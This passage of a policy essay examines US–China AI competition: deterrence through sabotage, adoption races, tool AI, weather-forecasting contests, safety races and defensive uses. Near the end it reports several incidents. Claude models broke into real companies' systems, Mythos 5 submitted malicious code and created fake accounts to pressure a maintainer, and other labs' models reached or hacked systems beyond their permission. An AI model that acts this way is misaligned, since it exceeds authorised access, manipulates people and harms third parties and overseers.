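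A false alarm in the spring of 2026 shows how bad intelligence could lead to a clash. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Inspectors would have much more trouble deciding whether a training run was about to produce superintelligence than they would checking a ship's containers.

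Governments may also have very little time to intervene. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence requires a stage of AI development that rivals can detect and interrupt. David Abecassis, who wrote it, worries that an intelligence explosion could be over in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it lasting months to years. A government could probably notice, argue about the evidence and act within a year, but it might not manage this in a month, especially if it wanted proof before attacking a nuclear power.

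### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that one clear case for sabotage would be a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people. But companies are approaching that point gradually, and there may be no particular day when AIs go from helping researchers to replacing them. Delaney warns that a country could add a little more compute and autonomy each month without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

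A precise rule would be easier to enforce but might miss the danger. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such limits would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. For example, a rule that a person must approve every change to a model would be clear, but a company could obey it by having someone approve every change without checking it.

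Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But automating a bit more research is less obviously a provocation than blacking out a rival's cities, so a country may do it without realising that its rival feels threatened. Hendrycks and Khoja would use talks to prevent such misunderstandings and, if talks failed, limited sabotage as a warning.

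### Could sabotage start a war?

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a warning of this kind would stay limited. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) repeats several objections that he and two colleagues made the year before. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. If leaders believed it anyway, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nuclear deterrence held because neither side could gain by striking first, but he argues that MAIM makes the first strike part of the system.

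Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself. They argue that a government that feared domination would consider sabotage even without a theory of it, and that agreed warnings would give both sides a chance to stop. They have a point, since ignoring the temptation to sabotage would not remove it. But they also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and those efforts did not prevent a war.

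Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. America would also watch foreign AI closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want America to focus on getting through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

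This approach suits a world in which AI improves gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. In that world, no single breakthrough lets one country dominate, and the main danger is a series of smaller attacks and accidents. Mazarr thought the first serious ones might come within months, and the Hugging Face incident fits that forecast. The acceleration that Amodei described in September is less consistent with gradual improvement.

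Promises could also fail when they mattered most. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how America could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise that binds America today might not bind it once it is much stronger and no longer cares about its reputation, or once a later president wants different things. But Patell and Guest point out that rivals would not need complete reassurance. Suppose China sees a 40% chance that America will gain a decisive advantage and a 50% chance that America would then use that advantage to crush China, for a total risk of 20%. If American promises cut the 50% to 20%, the total risk falls to 8%, which might be too low to justify starting a war.

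Mazarr would hide, spread out and protect data centres so that an attack would fail, while Hendrycks and Khoja want them to stay visible and vulnerable, and would treat heavy protection as a sign of aggression. Protection makes an attack less tempting, but hiding data centres would make an agreement much harder to check.

### How much agreement each idea needs

| | Verified slowdown | Joint laboratory | Deterrence |
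|---|---|---|---|
| Do both governments have to sign something? | Yes | Yes | Not at first |
| Do they have to detect secret projects? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do they need a limit on AI development? | Yes | No | Yes, though it can be vague |
| Do they have to share their best AI? | No, though Plan A shares methods | Yes | No |
| Does AI development slow down? | Yes | Only if both owners want it to | Only if the threats work |

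Deterrence avoids the hardest political step, because each government can threaten the other without first agreeing on who gives up what. But Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable versions of deterrence need verification and enforcement. Delaney also thinks a standoff could last for years only if each country could check that the other was not secretly building superintelligence. With those checks, deterrence would look much like a slowdown that each country enforced by threatening sabotage.

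*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium, partly because armed forces want some of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and partly because neither country would trust the other to stop. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues allow that the great powers could later develop superintelligence together, slowly and under supervision. The threat of sabotage would then protect the joint project from secret rivals, which Goldstein and Salib hope such a project could outspend.

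## Competing on adoption and useful applications

America and China will probably go on competing whatever they agree about AGI, so some writers would rather change what they compete on. That would help only if the new contest lacked the features that make a race to AGI dangerous. Four questions test this:

- Does the runner-up still gain? A country that expects to lose everything has a reason to sabotage its rival or start a war.
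- Can a country win without cutting safety? In a close race to AGI, a few months of extra precautions can cost the leader its place.
- Can outsiders measure progress? In the missile gap, America armed against Soviet missiles that did not exist.
- Does the contest avoid speeding up general capabilities? If it made AI better at everything, including AI research, it would bring AGI closer under another name.

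### Spreading AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy will win the AI race. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he describes that race as a marathon. He thinks America is wrongly preparing for a sprint, which people in national security circles imagine will end within a few years, when one country introduces AGI.

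He bases this on the history of general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. A hypothetical example shows why they matter so much. A country that leads the world in a new industry making up 2% of its economy, and raises output there by half, would grow its whole economy by 1%, while a rival that uses a general-purpose technology to raise output by 10% across 60% of its economy would grow by 6%.

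Ding told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands during the Industrial Revolution because it gradually spread iron machinery through its entire economy. Accounts of the period often concentrate instead on cotton, the fast-growing new industry. He makes a similar argument in China Leadership Monitor about the United States between 1870 and 1914. The country adapted machine tools, which cut and shape metal, to almost every branch of industry, though it did not dominate the most important inventions in electricity and chemicals. His third case is Japan, which many people in the 1980s expected to overtake America. According to a summary by the technology publisher O'Reilly, America kept its lead by building new technology into a wide range of ordinary work.

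A country that wants to invent something first will spend its money on advanced research and a small pool of top experts. Ding told Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, that a country seeking wide adoption should train many more ordinary engineers and build strong links between universities and industry. For AI, this might mean training thousands of people who can connect an existing model to a hospital's records or a factory's machines.

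The weak point of comparing AI to machine tools is that machine tools could not invent better versions of themselves, and AI might. In an intelligence explosion, the leader might gain more in a year than its rival gains from a decade of adoption. New inventions would still need factories, trained staff and buyers, as Bauschard argues about drones, so Ding's theory could still hold for economic growth. But the theory was not meant to explain a sudden military advantage, which is what advocates of winning the race fear most.

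It is also unclear which country is ahead on adoption. Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" judged by how well it spread technology. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, think China may already be years ahead. They report that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. Only 40% of American and European firms have built AI into their work. But China is strongest in robots and ports, and America still leads in software, so each country could win part of this contest.

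The country that adopts AI more slowly still gains a great deal. An American patient loses nothing when a Chinese hospital uses AI to read scans faster. The slower country might fall behind as a great power over several decades, as Ding argues, but such a slow decline leaves time to catch up and gives neither country an immediate reason to attack the other's data centres.

Klaassen and McDonald also believe that competing on adoption encourages safety, because people resist technology they do not trust. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. To close the gap, they recommend outside testing of AI systems, clear rules and protection for workers.

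But people can trust AI that isn't safe. Klaassen and McDonald themselves mention a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, who ranked misaligned AI last among threats to human existence. A public that worries so little could adopt dangerous AI quickly. Customers will punish a company whose chatbot keeps making mistakes they can see, but they can't see whether a model that behaves well today would resist its makers later.

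### Five races and "AI Plus"

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests between America and China. The countries are competing to invent the best AI, to build it into their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid.

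Ding wants America to stop treating AGI as a finish line. Kahl and Mitre want America to keep racing to AGI, with strict export controls and more compute for American laboratories, and to compete in the other races on their list as well. Their list is therefore a warning that America could reach the frontier first and still lose, not a substitute for the race to AGI.

Some of their contests are also much safer than others. Both economies can grow by adopting AI, but an army that falls behind in using it may lose a war, so competing on military adoption recreates the security dilemma. The contest to supply other countries with AI is zero-sum if governments measure success by market share. David Sacks did so as the White House's adviser on AI: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning."

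China has made adopting AI across the economy a national policy. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for more than 70% use of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. It does not pursue AGI, as the South China Morning Post points out, but it does stress the basic capabilities on which more advanced AI depends.

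China reports high AI adoption. In December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) put the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries at over 80%. China has also set up more than 30 national bases where companies can try out AI before they buy it. One in the city of Jinan will test AI in the software that factories use to design products and control production. By June, more than 700 million people in China, about half the population, were using generative AI, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

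These figures are hard to interpret. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration. A factory that uses a single AI camera to spot scratched parts might count the same as one that lets AI plan all its production. Officials who have to meet a target will be tempted to count the camera. America has a similar problem. Klaassen and McDonald cite a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that found no measurable effect on profit or loss in 95% of American AI projects. Governments could measure progress better by publishing what AI achieved, such as fewer defective parts or shorter waits for a diagnosis, and letting outsiders check a sample of the results.

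AI Plus's main weakness as an alternative to the AI race is that it could advance general capabilities. It encourages companies to use AI, but it also expands the supply of data, compute and talent, which frontier laboratories need. The report that counted 700 million users also announced China's first domestic cluster of 100,000 AI chips. A cluster of that size could be used to train a frontier model as well as to serve hospitals and factories.

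### Tool AI

Tegmark wants both countries to avoid this problem by competing on "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach particular goals. Anthony Aguirre makes a similar proposal. He and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Both think tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads, without anyone building AGI.

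Aguirre proposes limiting AI systems based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could build systems that are very strong in one of these, or in two under stricter rules, but not in all three.

| System | Highly skilled? | Handles most kinds of task? | Acts on its own? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts the shapes of proteins | Yes | No | No | Yes |
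| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with stricter rules |
| Chatbot that answers expert questions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with stricter rules |
| Agent that can do almost any office job unaided | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The line between the last two rows is the hardest to maintain. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by letting it run commands and feeding the results back to it. Companies have a strong reason to do this, because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice on how to do it. AI agents already write software, and China's adoption targets explicitly include agents. Aguirre would therefore back up his definition with limits on the compute companies use to train and run models, and with heavy legal liability for developers who approach the line.

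Tegmark's version depends less on a system's design. He puts the burden of proof on developers, who could release any AI they showed to be controllable. Critics object that this stretches the word "tool", which most people associate with simple objects such as hammers. An agent that ran a whole company would count as a tool if its developer could prove that people could always stop it. On this reading, the proposal comes close to a requirement that companies build AI safely. But many existing products might not pass, because he wants a numerical limit on the risk of losing control, and nobody can yet give a convincing limit for a large language model.

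Another objection is that people could use permitted tools to build forbidden AI. An assistant that never acts on its own could still explain how to write a better training program. Tegmark accepts this and says that reasonable standards would also ban highly capable unrestricted assistants while allowing more limited ones. With each such exception, regulators have to rely more on judging what each system can do and less on the simple difference between a tool and an agent.

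Tool AI does well on two of the four questions. The runner-up would benefit from its rival's cancer drug, and a contest confined to tools would slow progress towards AGI if governments could enforce the limits. But narrow tools can still be dangerous. A program that only finds and exploits software flaws could help start a war. Cheating would also be hard to detect. Although the two governments could easily see who had the better medicine, they would struggle to tell whether either country was secretly building an agent. They would need to trust each other or carry out the same inspections as under a slowdown.

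### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting already works much as Tegmark and Aguirre would like. Traditional forecasts use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how one day's conditions tend to lead to the next day's. The model can only forecast the weather, and a person decides whether to act on its forecasts.

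Chinese and American developers have been overtaking each other in AI weather forecasting for several years. In 2023 Huawei released Pangu-Weather, the first global AI model to outperform the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, according to *Asia Oceania Geosciences Society 2025 Conference Sessions on AI Applications* (2025). Other well-known models include Google DeepMind's GraphCast and FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai. Google Research's *WeatherBench 2*, a public scoreboard, compares the leading models and provides free code and data for checking the results. Developers train most of these models on ERA5, a free European reconstruction of past weather.

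They also need little compute compared with frontier AI. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips, according to Google Research. Even at top speed, the chips would have performed only about 2 × 10²² FLOP in that time, a fiftieth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The two countries could therefore continue this contest during a halt.

A good forecasting contest also has to stop competitors from tuning their models to answers they already know. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest does this by asking for forecasts of weather that hasn't happened yet. Every week since August 2025, teams have predicted temperature, air pressure and rainfall around the world three and four weeks ahead. Forecasts this far ahead are hard to make, but they give people time to stock up on food or prepare for an evacuation. ECMWF (2026) reports that more than 45 teams from over 20 countries took part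 in the first year.

For each place, a team gives the probability that the week's temperature will fall into each of five bands, from unusually cold to unusually warm. In the past, each band has occurred a fifth of the time, so someone who knew only the local climate would put 20% on every band. ECMWF compares each team with this simple forecast:

1. Take the four boundaries between the bands. For each, note the probability the team gave to temperatures below it.
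2. Subtract 1 if the temperature did turn out to be below the boundary, or 0 if it did not, and square the result.
3. Add up the four squares and divide by the same sum for the simple forecast.
4. Subtract the answer from 1 to get the skill score.

Suppose a team expects warm weather and gives the five bands 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%, from coldest to warmest. If the week falls in the warmest band, the team's squares add up to 0.57, compared with 1.2 for the simple forecast, so it scores 1 − 0.57/1.2, or about 0.53. If the week falls in the coldest band, the team's squares add up to 1.97 and it scores about −0.64. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a team that knows only the climate scores 0. Under this system, teams can't expect to raise their scores by exaggerating their confidence.

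In the winter of 2025–26, a team led by Microsoft came first. A team from the Jiangsu Climate Center in eastern China came second for forecasts three weeks ahead and third for forecasts four weeks ahead, while ECMWF itself came third and fourth respectively (ECMWF, 2026). Only seven teams beat the simple forecast that season. One of them combined the Chinese Academy of Sciences with the University of Washington and Nvidia, the American chip company (ECMWF, *DJF Period evaluation completed*, 2026). In spring, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University was among the top scorers.

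The losing teams could study the winners' methods because teams publish summaries of them. ECMWF has also released all the winter forecasts so that anyone can check the scores. The Jiangsu team said that its rainfall method took fewer than 100 extra lines of code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer, which makes it useful to countries without advanced chips. A member of the China Meteorological Administration sits on the contest's advisory board, alongside experts from Canada, Europe and Africa.

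The contest has done less to improve existing models than its rising scores suggest. ECMWF found that most of the growth in the number of skilful models came from new teams joining, while the number of established models that beat the simple forecast stayed fairly stable (*Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results*, 2026).

Better forecasts of tropical cyclones are valuable because these storms have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reported that the company's model could forecast a cyclone three days ahead as accurately as earlier models could two days ahead, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. The company tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024, then gave away the code and the trained model, so Chinese forecasters can use it too.

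In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start. The National Hurricane Center's blend of several models was better at predicting the storm's strength. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) also found that forecasters felt uneasy about relying on a model when they could not tell why it was right. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an official at the center told AFP that single models can "wildly flip" from one update to the next, so specialists still compare models and check them against data from aircraft and satellites.

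China has put more effort into getting warnings to other countries. Its online MAZU system combines satellite images with forecasts and estimates the damage a storm could do. More than 40 national weather agencies use it, according to *At MAZU's 'birthplace'* (Lin, Yu and Chen, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Forecasters can compare Chinese, American, European and Japanese predictions on one screen. Papua New Guinea's forecasters had the system when Cyclone Maila approached in April, according to China Economic Net's *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (2026). A Pakistani official said it gave the authorities extra days to organise evacuations during the 2026 monsoon. People's Daily's *China's MAZU initiative expands global access to AI-powered early warnings* (2026) reports that Xi promised in July to provide MAZU to 30 countries.

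Chinese state media have an interest in praising MAZU, and nobody has scored its warnings as ECMWF scores forecasts. But the rivalry works well even if both governments mainly want prestige. China gains influence by giving a poorer country a warning system, Google gains a reputation by giving everyone a better model, and a country can use both. A false alarm or a missed storm also damages the forecaster's reputation, so forecasters have little to gain from careless work.

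Weather forecasting is easier to score than most other fields, because the weather soon shows who was right and forecasters everywhere agree on what counts as rain. Medicine is harder. Klaassen and McDonald report that AI doctors developed at Tsinghua University in Beijing reached 93% accuracy, but such a figure means little unless outsiders know which illnesses and patients it covers, and hospitals cannot publish their records as freely as weather stations can. America and China could partly solve this by asking a third party to test both countries' systems on the same hidden set of cases. New drugs are easier to compare, because regulators already require trials and a drug that works in one country will usually work in the other.

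### Would useful AI feed the race anyway?

One objection is that adoption funds frontier development. A hospital's chatbot subscription helps pay for the developer's next model, and investors put more money into companies with fast-growing sales. Competing on adoption might therefore lead both countries to AGI sooner.

The reply to this objection is that serving customers also uses compute. Kokotajlo's proposal to reserve 80% of compute for customers takes advantage of this. If a company now splits 100 units of compute equally between research and customers, the rule would cut its research from 50 units to 20. The company could get back to 50 only by growing to 250 units overall. Rapid adoption might well pay for that growth within a few years, so the rule would have to become stricter to hold research down for longer. Without some such limit, the objection is largely right.

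Many useful applications of AI also rely on general models. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that 76% of generative AI users in China ask it questions, 48% use it for images or video, and 38% use it to handle text. A general chatbot can do all of these. Even hospitals often start with one. Klaassen and McDonald say that 260 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek, which was not designed for medicine. Someone who wants AI to help with everything will eventually want something close to AGI.

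Most users do not need the newest model. Klaassen and McDonald argue that in manufacturing, medicine, logistics and finance, a model somewhat behind the frontier can bring large gains if people use it widely and fit it into their work. A government could therefore subsidise companies to adopt existing models and train their staff, without subsidising frontier development. Specialised systems should have an advantage over general models where there is plenty of data and a clear right answer, as in forecasting. They are less likely to replace general models in office work, where the tasks keep changing.

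Kahl and Mitre worry that China will win over developing countries by exporting subsidised, "good enough" AI, along with tools for surveillance and censorship. If America responds with cheaper products and fewer conditions, both countries could lower their standards to win contracts. A government whose hospitals or police rely on one supplier's AI will also find it hard to switch, which gives suppliers a reason to sell early and fix faults later. Even MAZU creates some dependence, because an agency that uses it online relies on China to keep it running.

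Buyers can resist some of this by requiring outside safety tests, insisting on systems that run on local computers, and using products from both countries, as MAZU's users do with forecasts. Small, poor countries have little bargaining power alone, but they could agree on common requirements. These measures wouldn't help where the buyer wants surveillance. America and China would have to agree not to sell it, and China has shown no sign of wanting such an agreement.

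A more basic problem is that these contests may not persuade anyone to give up the race to AGI. Google makes both hurricane models and frontier models, and Huawei makes both weather models and AI chips, without having to choose between them. Adoption and useful applications are more likely to matter by changing what leaders think is at stake. In the two-country game described earlier, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a country had to be 55% confident that its rival would hold back before it would do the same, and fear of losing raised that to 90%. A country that expected to prosper in second place would need only 55%. If it also thought that winning alone was worth 8 points instead of 10, because the real gains come from putting AI to work, 40% would be enough.

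## Competing on safety, reliability and defence

Companies and countries could also compete to build the safest AI instead of the most powerful. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Suppose a hospital refuses to buy AI from any company that won't let outsiders test its models. One company invites testers in and wins the contract. Its rivals do the same to avoid losing the next one, and testing soon becomes normal. Regulators can speed this up by making the leader's practice compulsory, and the public can help by avoiding companies with a bad record. Of the four tests for a safer contest, measurement is the hardest to meet here, because a dangerous model can look safe.

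### Anthropic's record

The idea assumes that developers can make AI more or less dangerous. In his November essay, Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they understand the models' internal workings, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that this risk is fixed.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. PC Gamer quotes its best-known promise, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Under commitments made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, 13 more developers promised to follow by the next summit, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In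 Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

Companies have also begun to disclose embarrassing accidents. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported tests in which their models got into systems they were not supposed to reach, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Competition may not be the reason, though, since governments organised the Seoul summit, and a company whose model has broken into someone else's computers may expect the news to get out anyway.

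Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic (2026) dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required Anthropic to have certain safety measures in place for each level of capability. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), provides for published risk reports, outside reviews and a roadmap of safety goals.

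One of these goals was to build a system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline. A goal like this is easier to check than a promise to pause, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

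The rest of Anthropic's record for 2026 is mixed. In September, the company released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. It had never skipped this step before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). In October, Amodei defended the company's approach by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control (Constantin, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, 2026). On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

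Anthropic chose to pause nine months after dropping its promise to do so. The promise covered training, but the pause covers only general release. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to develop the next one.

Investors have not obviously rewarded caution. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while explaining how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from investors, but it delayed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words.

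### When would safety pay?

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a technology race suggests how large the rewards would have to be. In the original model, a team's score was its capability minus its safety level (*c* − *s*). A leader 0.3 ahead in capability of a completely hostile rival chose a safety level of only 0.3.

Now suppose that customers pay more for safer AI, and that the extra income makes up for half the ground a team loses by taking precautions. A team's score becomes *c* − *s*/2. The leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win, so the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. If the extra income made up for 70% of the lost ground, the leader could be completely safe and still win. If it more than made up for the lost ground, every team would improve its chances of winning by being safer.

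A minimum standard can help too. If both teams have to keep their safety at 0.5 or above, the second team can't overtake by dropping its precautions altogether, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win. But if the standard applies only to the leader, the second team can win with a safety level just below 0.2.

| Rule | Who wins? | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
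| No reward or standard | The leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Customers make up for half the lost ground | The leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| Both teams must reach 0.5 | The leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the leader must reach 0.5 | The second team | Just below 0.2 | Just above 80% |

The last row shows the situation Anthropic said it wanted to avoid when it gave up its promise to pause. Advocates of winning the race fear that safety rules applying only to American companies would lead to the same situation. Even then, a standard that set the leader back only slightly would do little harm, because the leader could meet it without losing its place. With a lead of 0.3, for example, a standard that set the leader back by 0.3 or less would change nothing.

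The model assumes that customers and rivals can see how safe each team really is. If they can't, a team can get the reward for safety just by looking safe.

### From companies to countries

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that American leadership should mean AI that is more useful, reliable and safe, not just more capable. They give OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, as one example of how fast a lead in raw capability disappears. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, but the model's release in September 2024 showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Users care about price, speed and reliability as well as capability, so an American company whose product made fewer mistakes could keep its customers even after a Chinese rival had matched its test scores.

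Arbel and Tokson want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules, as it does for rules on cars and prescription drugs. Companies would still compete, but they would have time to test their systems and would do so at least to avoid being sued.

Reliability and safety are different, however. An AI agent that can work for a week without making a mistake is a better product, but also better at AI research and at running a cyberattack. If America and China competed to build the most reliable agents, they could reach AGI sooner. The contest would be safer if it rewarded behaviour such as obeying a command to stop or refusing to help make a biological weapon.

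The US government has not adopted this idea of leadership. Arbel and Tokson quote Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But after a summer of accidents, the White House asked companies to do more about safety. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the official term for all AI).

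According to Mascellino, the accord sets out four layers of protection. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems unexpectedly. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems.

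In December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By then they also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance, according to wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

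Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", according to Basu. The accord could become a useful minimum standard if the companies agreed on demanding rules and published the results. But if each company writes its own rules, the least careful one will have little reason to improve.

The auditors may not be strict either, because the companies will choose and pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that only accredited auditors could meet, but the problem is real. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, the report was its only evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say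 that Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has promised evaluators more access.

Chinese companies have made similar promises. In 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a research academy under the industry ministry. Like the American accord, these commitments carry no penalties. In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised a year later. The framework lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI.

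For now, the two governments are making similar promises on safety separately, and neither seems to be trying to outdo the other. China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, came closest in May 2026, when he called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) took this as a sign that China might discuss a wide range of safety issues. But Xie didn't propose a way to measure who was ahead, and Trump presented the accord as proof that American companies could govern themselves, not as a challenge to China.

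That could change if other countries began choosing AI suppliers based on safety. A large buyer such as India could require the same outside tests of American and Chinese models and publish the results. A government that wanted its companies to win such contracts would then have a reason to care about their scores.

### Racing to build defences

The two countries could also compete to protect people from AI, for example by fixing software before AI can attack it or detecting outbreaks before they spread. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview with defenders in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had added another 150 organisations by June. Defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Somebody still has to write a fix for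 each flaw, and users have to install it.

Some of these flaws were in open-source code that much of the internet depends on, so a country can win this contest and still help its rival. Anthropic does not serve Chinese-controlled firms, but a Chinese bank that uses the same code becomes safer when it installs the fix.

But governments do not always report the flaws they find. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own hackers. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within 48 hours, which could help Chinese hackers as well as defenders. Even a fix can be dangerous, because attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't installed it.

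Governments often pursue defence and attack together. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes an executive order of June 2026 that tells officials to "harden" American computer systems and to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". A Chinese planner reading the order could reasonably prepare for America to do both. If America fixed its own networks first, it might feel freer to attack China's, much as a missile defence can make a nuclear attack seem less risky.

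AI built for defence can also act in ways its operators did not intend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. In a separate UK test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

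Detecting disease is safer to compete on, because knowing where people are ill does little to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic says that the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude during an Ebola outbreak to write its situation reports in under an hour instead of up to a day. It also says that an aid group in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital charts, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Both are success stories that Anthropic reports about its own product, but outsiders could score this kind of work by how many days earlier it detects an outbreak than other systems do. Research on which mutations would make a virus spread faster is much riskier, because it could help someone design a worse virus as well as help scientists prepare a vaccine.

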